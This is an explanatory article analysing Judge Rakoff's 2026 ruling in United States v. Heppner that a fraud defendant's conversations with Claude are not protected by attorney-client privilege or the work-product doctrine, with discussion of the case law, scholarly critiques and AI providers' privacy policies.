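# United States v. Heppner: Judge Rakoff's ruling that AI chats are not legally privileged

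## The Heppner case and the two protections claimed

On February 10, 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal fraud prosecution in Manhattan, that prosecutors may read the defendant's conversations with an AI chatbot about his own defense. The defense had claimed two protections for the roughly thirty-one documents at issue. The attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain or give legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material prepared in anticipation of litigation. Rakoff held that neither protected the documents.

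### The charges and the chats

Bradley Heppner, a Dallas businessman, founded the financial services company Beneficient and became chairman of GWG Holdings, a Nasdaq-traded company that sold bonds to small investors, most of them retirees. In a press release of November 4, 2025, *Former CEO And Board Chairman Charged With Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accused him of looting GWG through Beneficient. Prosecutors alleged that he created a $141 million debt that Beneficient supposedly owed to a shell company, and told a committee of GWG's board that the shell company he controlled was independent of him. By their account, GWG put about $300 million or more into Beneficient, and over $150 million of that reached Heppner, who spent some of it on his mansion and ranch. Prosecutors also alleged that he misled auditors with backdated paperwork and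 doctored board minutes that later went to the Securities and Exchange Commission. GWG filed for bankruptcy, unable to pay the more than $1 billion it owed to tens of thousands of bondholders.

The indictment charged him with securities fraud, wire fraud, conspiracy to commit both, false statements to auditors and falsifying corporate records. The conspiracy charge carries up to five years in prison and each of the others up to twenty. A jury convicted him of the first four charges in May 2026, according to *US v. Heppner, 25 Cr. 503* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025, updated 2026). He reportedly plans to appeal (Kelly, 2026, *GWG's Heppner hires Puff Daddy's attorneys as criminal sentencing looms*).

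Heppner began discussing his case with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, at some point in 2025, before his arrest. By then, a grand jury (a panel of citizens that decides whether the evidence justifies charges, and that can compel people to hand over documents or testify) had sent him a subpoena. Discussions with the government had also made it clear that he was the target of the investigation, the person prosecutors were looking to charge. He already had lawyers, as the law firm Debevoise noted in *SDNY Rules AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026), but they had not suggested that he use Claude.

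The main record of what followed is Rakoff's (2026) twelve-page opinion in *United States v. Heppner*. Heppner's lawyer told the court that the Claude sessions produced reports that "outlined defense strategy" and set out the factual and legal arguments Heppner might make against the charges the defense expected. The lawyer said Heppner was preparing them in anticipation of a possible indictment. Rakoff does not quote the reports, and the prosecutors had agreed not to read them before the ruling, so the argument in court relied on how Heppner's lawyers described them.

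The grand jury indicted Heppner on October 28, 2025, and the court unsealed the indictment on November 4. Agents arrested him in Dallas that morning. (Rakoff dates the arrest to November 4 in one passage and November 5 in another. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced the arrest on November 4 and said Heppner would appear before a Texas court the next day, which probably explains the later date.) In connection with the arrest, FBI agents searched his home under a warrant and seized many documents and electronic devices. On November 10, Heppner pleaded not guilty in Manhattan and the court released him on bond, with trial set for April 6, 2026.

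### The dispute over the documents

Lawyers usually fight over privilege in discovery, the stage before trial in which each side can demand documents and information from the other. A party who thinks a document is protected withholds it, and the other side must ask a judge to order production. Heppner could not withhold his documents because agents had seized them under a warrant, whose validity his lawyers did not challenge. The defense therefore had to persuade prosecutors to leave alone documents they already had.

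According to the law firm Steptoe, the defense told prosecutors soon after the search that Heppner had run queries about the investigation through Claude and that the results were protected. His lawyers listed about thirty-one such documents, which the court later called the AI Documents, in a privilege log. The log lists each item a party wants to withhold and the reason, so that the opponent can contest the claim without seeing the contents. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, the entry described AI-generated analysis "conveying facts to counsel for the purpose of obtaining legal advice." The two sides then signed an agreement that the government would set the AI Documents aside and not inspect them until the court had ruled.

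The defense gave three grounds for its claim. What Heppner typed into Claude included information he had learned from his lawyers. He had created the documents to talk to his lawyers and get their advice, and he had later shared the contents with them. The claim needed these links to his lawyers because no lawyer took part in the conversations.

But the defense also conceded two facts that weakened its case considerably. Heppner's lawyers acknowledged in writing that they "did not direct" him to run Claude searches, and confirmed at the hearing that he had prepared the documents of his own volition. They also accepted that, although the documents did "affect" their strategy afterwards, they did not "reflect" that strategy when Heppner made them. The distinction is important because a document that reflects a lawyer's strategy gives a prosecutor a view of the lawyer's plan. If the document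 only affected the strategy later, the prosecutor learns what the client was thinking but can only guess what the lawyer did with it.

This second concession is in some tension with the claim that Heppner had given Claude information from his lawyers. Both can be true, because a lawyer can pass on facts about an investigation without revealing his strategy. But once counsel had agreed that the documents did not show counsel's thinking, the lawyers' contribution to them seemed rather small, and Rakoff remarks that counsel raised the point at the hearing only "in passing."

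On February 6, 2026, the government asked the court to rule that the documents were not protected. *Federal Court Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected by Privilege* (2026), by the law firm Chapman and Cutler, summarizes the motion. Prosecutors compared Heppner's use of Claude to asking friends about his legal position, which creates no privilege. They cited Anthropic's published terms, which disclaim legal advice and allow the company to share user data with others. They also argued that sending an unprotected document to a lawyer does not make it protected. They opposed work-product protection because Heppner had acted on his own initiative.

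Four days later, at a pretrial conference, Rakoff heard argument from both sides and announced that he was granting the motion. He found no basis for either claim, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026). He issued his written reasons on February 17. In the week between, lawyers advising clients had to rely on the motion, the hearing and a brief docket entry. On February 16, Chapman and Cutler warned that the ruling could have far-reaching consequences for anyone who uses public AI tools to research a legal problem.

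### The attorney-client privilege

For the definition of the privilege, Rakoff turned to *United States v. Mejia*, a 2011 decision of the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, the court that hears appeals from federal trial courts in New York. Judge Rosemary Pooler wrote it, and it also circulates under the name of the other defendant. As Pooler (2011) put it in *United States v. Rodriguez*, the privilege protects communications that meet three conditions:

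1. they pass between a client and his or her attorney;
2. the parties intend them to be confidential, and in fact keep them so;
3. their purpose is to obtain or provide legal advice.

The person who claims the privilege has to establish all three elements, and *Mejia* shows how easily a claim can fail on one. Joel Rodriguez, in jail on drug charges, called his sister and asked her to have their brother tell his lawyer that he wanted to plead guilty before he was indicted. Rodriguez knew that the jail recorded inmates' calls, and prosecutors played part of the recording at his trial. On appeal, he argued that the message was meant only for his lawyer and concerned whether to plead guilty, perhaps the most important question a defense lawyer advises on.

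Pooler accepted that advice of this sort is basic to a defense lawyer's job but still upheld the use of the recording. A communication needs a legal purpose to be privileged, but that alone is not enough. The recording was equivalent to an unsympathetic third party listening in, and Rodriguez still told his sister the substance of the message. He could have called his lawyer on an unmonitored line, or told his sister only that he had something important to discuss. The appeals court thought it reasonable to expect a client who wants secrecy to take some step to preserve it.

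*Mejia* also involves waiver, the loss of an existing protection, usually because its holder discloses the protected material to someone else. For example, if a client forwards his lawyer's confidential letter of advice to a business rival, the letter ordinarily loses its privilege. A communication that never met the three conditions has no privilege to lose, but courts do not always keep the two situations separate. Pooler wrote both that Rodriguez's call was not made in confidence and that making it waived the privilege. The main dispute in *Heppner* was whether the exchanges with Claude had ever been privileged. Waiver is relevant to the defense's first ground, because some of what Heppner's lawyers had told him may well have been privileged until he typed it into Claude.

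The privilege exists to encourage "full and frank communication between attorneys and their clients," in the Supreme Court's words, which Pooler repeats. A client who fears that his words will reach the other side will hold things back, and a lawyer who knows only half the story gives bad advice. The privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts. A driver who tells his lawyer that he ran a red light cannot be forced to reveal that conversation, but the fact that he ran the light is not privileged.

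### The work-product doctrine

The second protection grew out of the sinking of a tug in the Delaware River at Philadelphia in February 1943, in which five of the nine crew drowned. Three days later the owners hired a law firm to defend them against the lawsuits they expected. One of its lawyers, Samuel Fortenbaugh, privately interviewed the four survivors, took signed statements from them, and made notes of what some other witnesses told him. The representative of one of the dead men sued and asked the owners for exact copies of any written statements from the crew and a detailed account of any oral ones. The owners and Fortenbaugh refused, so the trial court held them in contempt and ordered them imprisoned until they complied.

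The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). The justices agreed with the plaintiff that the attorney-client privilege did not cover this material, because what a lawyer learns from a witness does not come from his client, and notes he writes for his own use are not communications with anybody. But they refused to let the plaintiff have it on demand. The Court reasoned that a lawyer preparing a case needs some privacy to gather information, sort the relevant from the irrelevant, form theories and plan. If opponents could call for the resulting papers whenever they liked, it said, "much of what is now put down in writing would remain unwritten." In a separate opinion agreeing with the Court, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that discovery was hardly meant to let lawyers do their work "on wits borrowed from the adversary."

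The plaintiff could still learn the facts of the sinking by questioning the owners, reading the survivors' testimony from a public hearing, or talking to the survivors himself. The protection was also qualified from the start, so a strong enough need can overcome it. The U.S. Supreme Court said that an opponent could obtain a witness's written statement by showing adequate reasons, such as the witness being unreachable. It was far stricter about Fortenbaugh's own recollections of what people had told him, and did not believe any showing would justify their production in the circumstances of that case. This stricter treatment gave rise to the category lawyers call opinion work product, which covers material that reveals mental impressions, conclusions or legal theories and gets the strongest protection.

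*Hickman* was a civil suit over papers a lawyer had collected himself. In *United States v. Nobles* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the doctrine also applied in criminal cases and to work by people other than lawyers. A man on trial for bank robbery wanted to discredit two eyewitnesses by calling a defense investigator who had interviewed them. The trial judge ruled that if the investigator testified about the interviews, prosecutors could see the relevant parts of his written report. The defense refused to hand over the report, so the judge excluded that testimony.

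The justices upheld the judge's ruling. They said that the doctrine applies in criminal cases, where its role is "even more vital" than in civil ones. They also said that it covers the work of a lawyer's agents, because lawyers rely on investigators and other helpers. But the defense had waived the protection for the matters on which it wanted the investigator to testify. It could not present his account of the interviews to the jury while withholding the report that might contradict it.

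Rakoff also draws on *Nobles* to open his discussion of work product, quoting its statement that the doctrine at its core shelters "the mental processes of the attorney." The difficulty for the defense was that Heppner's reports recorded the mental processes of a client. Judges disagree about whether the doctrine protects anything beyond that core.

The U.S. Supreme Court described the work product doctrine as distinct from the attorney-client privilege and broader than it. Each can protect material that the other does not. Suppose a customer slips on a bakery's wet floor and threatens to sue, and the baker's lawyer interviews a delivery driver who saw the fall and types up notes. The notes are work product because the lawyer made them in anticipation of a lawsuit, but the attorney-client privilege does not cover them because the driver is not the client. If the baker had emailed the same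 lawyer a year earlier to ask whether her lease allowed tables on the sidewalk, that email would be privileged but would not be work product, because nobody was expecting litigation at the time.

This is why Heppner's lawyers claimed both protections. A judge could think that talking to Claude was nothing like talking to a lawyer and still accept that Heppner wrote his reports to prepare for a criminal case. Rakoff was willing to assume this for the sake of argument, but ruled against him on other grounds.

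### Why courts read both narrowly, and the question in this case

Each protection keeps relevant evidence from people who are trying to find out what happened. Courts presume that a trial should have all the relevant evidence, so they treat a privilege as an exception that must be justified. Pooler wrote that courts apply the attorney-client privilege only where it is necessary to achieve its purpose, because it withholds relevant information. The Second Circuit has taken a similar view of work product, quoting the Supreme Court's 1974 decision on President Nixon's tapes to say that such protections are not "lightly created nor expansively construed." In a criminal case, a privilege may shield a guilty defendant or keep an innocent one from obtaining the document that would have cleared him.

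Courts can value a protection and still read it narrowly. *Hickman* gave lawyers a protection that the text of the discovery rules did not contain, because the justices thought litigation would go badly without it, and they put the burden on whoever wanted to overcome it. Narrow reading affects the doubtful cases. Someone who asks a court to extend a privilege to a new kind of conversation has to show that the old reasons for it apply there too, and will probably lose if they apply only in part. Heppner was asking for this kind of extension, to conversations with a piece of software.

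Rakoff believed that no American court had faced the question before, and the parties had found no earlier case. He noted that most published decisions about generative AI dealt with lawyers who had misused it. He framed the question as whether either protection covers what a user communicates to "a publicly available AI platform in connection with a pending criminal investigation." That wording limits the ruling in two ways. Heppner was using a service open to the public, not a system that his lawyers had set up for him or one that a company runs under a negotiated contract. He was also the target of a criminal investigation and already had lawyers acting for him, unlike someone fighting a civil suit alone.

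Rakoff ruled that neither protection applied to the AI Documents. They lacked at least two of the three elements of attorney-client privilege, and perhaps all three. They did not qualify as work product because Heppner had not prepared them at his lawyers' request and they did not disclose his lawyers' strategy.

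## Whether a chatbot can take the lawyer's place

Rakoff needed one paragraph to find that the AI Documents lacked the first element of the attorney-client privilege. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The privilege protects communications between a client and an attorney.
2. Claude is not an attorney.
3. Where there is no attorney-client relationship, the privilege does not cover "the discussion of legal issues between two non-attorneys."
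4. Therefore the privilege does not cover Heppner's exchanges with Claude.

Rakoff wrote that Claude's not being a lawyer "alone disposes of Heppner's claim." On this reasoning, the government would have won even if the chats had been confidential and Heppner had sought only legal advice from them.

Heppner never argued that Claude was an attorney, so nobody disputed the second premise. The first is standard law, and some courts word it more strictly than the Second Circuit does. In the Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from Maryland down to South Carolina, the person who receives the communication must be "a member of the bar of a court, or his subordinate" and must be acting as a lawyer at the time, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. ("Subordinate" lets in clerks and other helpers, who have rules of their own.)

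Courts still apply the privilege when a client confides in an impostor whom he reasonably takes for a licensed attorney, as the law professors Roth and Wexler (2026) point out in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*. A user who reasonably believed that a licensed attorney was typing the replies might therefore have a claim. Heppner could hardly make that claim, since he already had real lawyers and seems to have known that Claude was a chatbot.

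### The OpenAI ruling on non-attorneys

The third premise comes from the copyright litigation that authors and news publishers brought against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Rakoff seems to be quoting an order of October 1, 2025, in which Magistrate Judge Ona Wang reviewed documents OpenAI wanted to withhold. They included messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which ten people discussed deleting material from Library Genesis, a pirate library. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025) quotes Wang's finding that the vast majority of the messages contained no request for legal advice and that "counsel does not once weigh in." All a lawyer had done was rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear," and Wang held that the new name was not privileged either.

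OpenAI had also withheld a spreadsheet of AI prompts and outputs, which came closer to Heppner's case. OpenAI argued that employees and lawyers generated the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance. Favro writes in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that Wang rejected the privilege claim because the spreadsheet had no privilege label and no comments from counsel. Two entries suggesting that somebody contact a lawyer were not enough. Wang treated the spreadsheet as an ordinary business document, and in Favro's account her reasoning did not depend on whether the people typing the prompts had been communicating with anyone.

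The order therefore supports the third premise for conversations between people. The "two non-attorneys" were colleagues, and Rakoff had to assume that Claude could be one of the two. But Wang also let OpenAI withhold a few passages in emails and Slack messages that recorded advice its lawyers had already given, so a conversation without a lawyer can still contain privileged material, at least inside the client company.

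This dispute is easy to confuse with another in the same litigation, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*. In February 2026, Stein (2026) set aside Wang's order of November 24, 2025, which concerned whether OpenAI had waived the privilege by giving a reason for deleting its pirated books. Stein's ruling does not affect the point about non-attorneys.

### How far the argument reaches

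Even some of the ruling's critics accept this part of it. Justin Curl, a law student, and Mihir Kshirsagar, who runs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, think much of Rakoff's reasoning is harmful. But in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner* (2026), they call the first ground correct and say he should have stopped there. They argue that if Heppner had searched Google for "securities fraud defense strategies" and later given his lawyer the results, the search would not have been privileged, and neither would a conversation with a knowledgeable friend who was not a lawyer. Kemp, in *The First Federal AI Privilege Ruling Gets the Right Result*, also thinks Rakoff had sufficient grounds without going into confidentiality.

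No contract can make Claude an attorney, so a company that pays for an enterprise account with strict limits on data has the same problem under this element as a person using a consumer account. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) draws this conclusion about some business services that let employees who are not lawyers ask legal questions. If Rakoff had ruled only on this narrow ground, as Curl and Kshirsagar wanted, he would have said less about privacy policies, but these employees would still face the same problem.

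### The objection that Claude is only software

Before Rakoff wrote his opinion, some commentators had argued that it was irrelevant whether Claude was an attorney. A client who types a memo is not talking to the word processor, so it doesn't matter whether the word processor is an attorney. If using Claude is like this, there was no discussion between two non-attorneys, and the third premise does not apply.

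Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, whose company sells an AI platform to courts, developed this objection in a law journal article after the ruling. According to eDiscovery Today's *The Machine Isn’t the Interlocutor* (2026), they accuse Rakoff of treating a program as a person. Claude predicts statistically likely tokens (words or pieces of words), and they group it with calculators and search engines. They think a court should first decide whether the information a client types in is already privileged, and then whether entering it into the tool waived the privilege. If it did not, they write, "Privilege in the inputs carries into the outputs."

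The commentators objected that using software leaves an existing privilege intact. Rakoff first replied that using a word processor is not "intrinsically privileged" either. This is true, and it rules out any claim that software made Heppner's documents privileged, but it does not answer the objection. A client who opens her lawyer's letter of advice in a word processor keeps the privilege in the letter, even though word processing is not itself privileged.

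Whether this gap in the reply helps Heppner depends on what privilege he already had. Roth and Wexler imagine a client who tells his attorney that he robbed a bank, and that night writes in his diary about both the robbery and telling his lawyer. The conversation stays privileged, and prosecutors cannot use the diary as a reason to question the lawyer. But if they find the diary in a lawful search, they can read the confession in it, because the diary is not a communication with the lawyer. The same goes for a chat in which a client repeats what he has told his attorney. So McCormack and Klapper are wrong to suppose that privileged information stays privileged in every new document that repeats it. Roth and Wexler disagree with Rakoff's result, but they think he was right to ask whether the exchanges were privileged in themselves.

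Rakoff's reasoning is harder to defend for notes that a client writes for a lawyer. Roth and Wexler cite an essay on the *Harvard Law Review* blog in which Elizabeth Guo collects cases where courts applied the privilege to notes that clients had made in Google Docs or Google Slides before talking to their attorneys. The fact that Google is not an attorney apparently did not matter to the judges in those cases.

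In his discussion of confidentiality, Rakoff accepts that privilege can cover confidential notes that a client prepares to share with an attorney, citing a 2006 Second Circuit decision, *United States v. DeFonte*. He says Heppner's documents were different because Heppner had first shared the equivalent of his notes with "a third-party, Claude." But a client writing notes alone is not communicating with an attorney at that moment either. The first ground, that Claude is not an attorney, is therefore less sufficient on its own than Rakoff claims. It defeats the privilege claim only if Claude was also more than a tool Heppner used to write.

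### The appeal to a human relationship

Rakoff's second reply was that the comparison with software "only cuts against" the privilege. He wrote that all recognized privileges require "a trusting human relationship," which for a client means a relationship with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties (legal duties to put the client's interests first) and can face discipline for breaking them. He took the phrase "a trusting human relationship" from the law professor Ira Robbins, whose essay *Against an AI Privilege* (2025) argues that it would be premature to create a new privilege for conversations with AI. An EDRM commentary with the same title (2026) quotes Robbins's list of what recognized privileges share, in which the recipient's enforceable duty of confidentiality comes right after the human relationship.

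The reply works well against the view that Claude should count as a kind of lawyer. Daily Journal's *The illusion of the confidant* points out that lawyers answer to a disciplinary body and may not use a client's secrets against him, while Claude is under no such restraint. A client whose lawyer reveals his secrets can complain to the bar, which has no authority over Claude.

The reply does not work against the claim that Claude is like a word processor, however, because Google Docs and legal pads have no fiduciary duties either. If a client needed a trusting relationship with whatever he writes on, notes for a lawyer would never be privileged, and Rakoff accepts that they can be. The relationship that counts is the one with the lawyer, and Heppner had that, so the absence of a human relationship with Claude does not settle whether his documents were privileged. He still had to show that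 they were part of his relationship with his lawyers, which is difficult when the lawyers were not involved in making them.

Curl and Kshirsagar also accuse Rakoff of contradicting himself. He treats Claude as software when he discusses relationships, but a page later he describes Heppner as "communicating" with it and sharing his secrets with a third party. The charge seems a little unfair, because Rakoff can be read as making a consistent argument that either Claude took part in a discussion as a non-lawyer, or it was only software and Heppner had no relationship with it that a privilege could protect. But this argument leaves out the client who uses software to prepare to talk to his own lawyer, which is how Heppner's lawyers described what he had done.

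Adam Gajadharsingh, who handles discovery for Google, made a similar complaint in HaystackID's webcast *The AI eDiscovery Sea Change*. He argued that Rakoff should have asked whether the client was using AI to communicate with counsel, rather than whether a conversation with AI could be privileged. Google has an interest in the answer because it sells both chatbots and cloud documents, but he is right that these are different questions.

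### Claude as an interlocutor

*Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) defends a view that Rakoff took for granted, that Claude functions as a partner in a conversation. The writers are a federal judge's law clerk and two summer interns, writing in a personal capacity. They point out that a cloud drive stores text and a calculator computes, while generative AI produces new replies that often resemble a person's and are sometimes invented.

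Langan and colleagues also dispute McCormack and Klapper's proposal for deciding when a technology counts as a third party. The proposal would have a court consider whether the technology carries the risks of telling a secret to a person, who might testify, have to hand over what he knows, or decide to talk. McCormack and Klapper say Claude presents none of these risks. Langan and colleagues reply that the article cites no authority specifically for this three-part test. They add that some AI systems keep a memory across sessions, so a system might recall what a user typed and be made to produce it. They see little difference between that and compelled testimony under a test that is supposed to look at function.

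The test is also weak because the company matters as much as the program. Nobody can subpoena Claude, but Anthropic is a legal person with records. In *United States v. Kim*, a June 2026 case that Roth and Wexler cite, prosecutors used a warrant to seek a defendant's ChatGPT prompts from OpenAI. Rakoff's defenders still have a problem, because prosecutors can also serve a warrant on Google, and courts have not therefore concluded that everything in Google Docs is a conversation with Google.

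The emphasis on new content also fits poorly with how courts treat people. The jail's system in *Mejia* recorded without responding, and it still helped defeat Rodriguez's claim of privilege. So Claude's ability to answer cannot be what makes it a third party. But its answers do show that part of what Heppner gave his lawyers did not come from him. The privilege exists so that clients will tell their lawyers what they know, and a legal theory that Claude supplied is a poor example of that.

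Supporters of the software view compare Claude with Westlaw and Lexis, the databases where lawyers look up cases. Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* notes that a lawyer's search history can reveal strategy, and that courts did not treat privilege as waived merely because an outside company processed the searches. Lawyers once had similar worries about email. Some ethics opinions warned that it might be too insecure for privileged messages, before courts settled on requiring reasonable precautions.

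This comparison helps Heppner less than it seems to. The decisions that Roth and Wexler cite on legal research protect research that an attorney does in response to a client's request. They show that sending a query to an outside company does not necessarily destroy the privilege that already covers a lawyer's work. A client searching on his own has no lawyer's work to protect, so his search is like the Google search that Curl and Kshirsagar describe.

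Roth and Wexler suggest a spectrum with Google Docs at one end, human experts at the other, and Westlaw and chatbots somewhere in the middle. They reject the comparison with Google Docs because clients use chatbots to acquire expertise as well as to organize their thoughts, and they worry that treating a chatbot as a mere conduit would make even pointless prompts secret. But they do not think a chatbot is quite like a human expert either.

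### One outline written four ways

Suppose prosecutors suspect a building contractor of overbilling a city. Before her next meeting with her lawyer, she writes an outline of her defense. It contains a timeline of her invoices, her lawyer's remark that prosecutors care most about the ones from March, and her own argument that a city official approved the extra costs. She brings the outline to the meeting, and they discuss it.

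If she writes the outline by hand and shows it to nobody else, she has a decent claim to privilege, because these are confidential notes for her attorney. The claim is not certain. Curl and Kshirsagar think that if agents had seized a legal pad from Heppner's desk before he gave it to his lawyers, it would probably have been unprotected. If she wrote the outline only to clear her head, it is much like the bank robber's diary.

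If she types it in Google Docs, the text sits on a company's servers, but on the software view that changes nothing. Langan and colleagues accept that courts have not treated ordinary cloud storage as destroying confidentiality, so the two camps agree. They should also agree about a spelling checker, which alters a few letters and adds nothing to her defense, though one that rewrote whole sentences would be harder to classify. Curl and Kshirsagar note that many document and email programs now have AI built in. She might therefore use AI without deciding to consult a chatbot.

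She might paste the outline into Claude and ask it to fix the grammar and put the invoices in date order. Or she might ask what other defenses she has, and get back an argument that the city accepted the extra costs by paying the March invoices without complaint. On McCormack and Klapper's view, any privilege in her outline covers both results. On Rakoff's reasoning, neither is privileged, because in both cases she has given her notes to a non-lawyer. But the reason Langan and colleagues give for calling Claude an interlocutor is persuasive only for the second request, since in the first Claude does little more than the spelling checker.

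A rule based on how the tool is used, rather than on what the tool is, would treat the two requests differently, and it seems the better rule. It probably would not have protected most of Heppner's documents, because the reports his lawyers described sound like the second request. But Rakoff did not separate what Heppner gave Claude from what Claude gave him, and his reasoning did not require him to.

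## Whether chats with a commercial AI service are confidential

The attorney-client privilege covers only confidential communications. In *Mejia*, Rodriguez's message to his lawyer was not confidential because he gave it to his sister over a recorded jail phone line. Rakoff held that Heppner's chats were not confidential either, mainly because of what Anthropic's privacy policy lets the company do with users' data. Unlike the finding that Claude is not an attorney, which applies to every chatbot, the confidentiality finding depends on the terms of the particular service, so it could be different for another product, or for Claude if its terms change.

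Arguments about confidentiality often run together three ideas:

- secrecy in fact, meaning that no outsider has read the communication;
- a reasonable expectation of confidentiality, meaning that a sensible person in the client's position would expect it to stay private;
- a provider's legal power to disclose, meaning that the company carrying or storing the text has the right to pass it on.

Suppose an accountant keeps a letter to her lawyer in a rented office, and the lease lets the landlord enter to repair the pipes. The landlord could read the letter, but he has not, and she can reasonably expect that he won't. If she knew that he photographed his tenants' papers every evening, that expectation would be unreasonable, even if he skipped her office.

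Rakoff concludes that Heppner could not reasonably expect his chats to be confidential, and he infers this largely from what Anthropic was free to do with them. A provider's legal powers are not part of the definition in *Mejia*, but they are evidence of what a user could reasonably expect. Rakoff cites no evidence that anyone at Anthropic read the chats, and the FBI took the documents from Heppner's home, not from the company.

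### The court's reading of the privacy policy

Rakoff wrote that the exchanges were not confidential, "not merely because" Heppner had communicated with a third-party platform but also because users of Claude consent to a written privacy policy. By his account, Anthropic collects what users type and what Claude replies, uses this data to train Claude, and reserves the right to disclose it to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities." He added that the policy puts users on notice that Anthropic may disclose their data in connection with disputes and litigation even without a subpoena.

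Anthropic keeps the version he cited, effective February 19, 2025, in an online archive. His description is accurate about collection but not about training. In its *Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised that it "will not use your Inputs or Outputs to train our models" unless it had flagged the conversation for a safety review, the user had reported the material (for example, by rating an answer), or the user had explicitly opted in. Another passage lists "Data that our users or crowd workers provide" among the training sources, and someone who read only that passage could easily conclude that Anthropic trained on everything. Under the full policy, however, an ordinary user who rated no answers and changed no settings could expect the company not to train on most of his chats, though he could not control which ones it flagged.

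Rakoff is closer to the text on disclosure. He omits the phrase "as required by law" from Anthropic's statement that it could give data to regulators. The omission may not matter much, since the same sentence also covers answering authorities' requests and assisting their investigations, and it is unclear how far the phrase limits those. Anthropic also reserved the right to disclose data to third parties "in connection with claims, disputes or litigation," without mentioning a subpoena. Rakoff could fairly read that as a power to disclose voluntarily. However, companies write such clauses broadly to protect themselves, and the clause does not show how often Anthropic uses the power.

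The mistake about training therefore weakens his argument but does not defeat it, because a reader who thinks the power to disclose is enough can reach the same result without relying on the point about training.

Rodriguez knew that the jail recorded its calls, but Rakoff does not find that Heppner had read the privacy policy, only that users consent to it. Such consent usually binds someone to a contract, but it is weaker evidence of what a sensible user expects. Three Milbank lawyers, writing for Bloomberg Government, suggest that many consumers expect a paid AI service to be at least as private as their email, which is often free.

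### Which terms applied, and what they are now

Rakoff gives only the year of the chats, 2025. According to PPC Land's *DOJ argues conversations with Claude AI aren't legally privileged* (2026), the policy prosecutors cited was in effect when Heppner used Claude. But the Milbank lawyers in Bloomberg Government point out that prosecutors quoted the consumer policy but provided no documents showing which terms governed Heppner's account. They add that the judge ruled before the defense could file an opposition brief.

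The date matters because Anthropic changed its policy several times that year, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. A new version replaced the one in the opinion on May 1, 2025, after about ten weeks. Anthropic describes the May change as an added reference to a program for development partners, so chats from that summer came under much the same terms.

In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), Anthropic announced that people with Free, Pro and Max accounts could choose whether it trained on their new or resumed chats. The new terms applied immediately to anyone who accepted them early, and after October 8 existing users had to make a choice to continue using Claude. If a user allowed training, Anthropic would keep their chats for five years; otherwise, its existing 30-day period would apply. The company presented this as giving users control. Wheeler (2025),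 in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, classified it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms permitted training unless the user turned it off.

By his lawyer's account, Heppner wrote the reports before his indictment on October 28. He probably wrote them under the old promise not to train on chats, unless he accepted the new terms early or wrote in the last few weeks before the indictment. The opinion's remark about training fits the terms in force on the day of the ruling better than the terms the opinion cites.

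Anthropic's current consumer policy took effect on July 8, 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, Anthropic may still train on chats unless the user opts out in the account settings, and opting out does not cover conversations that it flags for safety review or that the user submits as feedback.

Other companies have similar arrangements. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, compared the terms of four large providers and found that OpenAI trained by default on chats from both free and Plus accounts, while xAI automatically enrolled everyone who used the social network X. Rating an answer in ChatGPT could make the entire conversation available for training even if the user had opted out. ChatGPT's "Temporary Chat" conversations stayed on OpenAI's servers for up to 30 days. A judge deciding confidentiality from the terms might therefore need to know the company,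 account type, date, and settings, and whether the user had rated an answer.

### The order on 20 million ChatGPT logs

Rakoff also relied on a January 5, 2026 ruling in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. The plaintiffs had asked for 120 million logs of ChatGPT conversations, out of the tens of billions that OpenAI stores. OpenAI offered 20 million, with identifying details removed, and the plaintiffs agreed. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search those logs and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

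Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal on November 7 and ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample. She thought even unrelated conversations could be relevant to fair use, a copyright defense that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that the plaintiffs had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were unrelated to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs.

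District Judge Sidney Stein made the January ruling, which upheld Magistrate Judge Wang's orders. Magistrate judges handle many disputes before trial, and a district judge can review their orders. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein as finding Wang's orders "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law." That standard is deferential, so Stein did not have to decide whether he would have struck the same balance himself.

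OpenAI relied mainly on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 Second Circuit decision about wiretapped phone calls. Stein saw two differences, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). The government had recorded those calls secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and nobody disputed that OpenAI could lawfully keep them. According to Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery* (2026), he reasoned that users have weaker privacy interests than people on secretly recorded calls. He considered users sufficiently protected by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order, which limits how the parties may use confidential material.

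Rakoff concluded from this that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform that retains them in the normal course of business. That phrase is his own, and it goes further than Stein's decision. According to National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026), the court acknowledged that users' privacy interests were "sincere." An interest can be weaker than a wiretapped caller's and still be substantial. If users had almost no privacy interest in their chats, there would have been little reason to remove their names.

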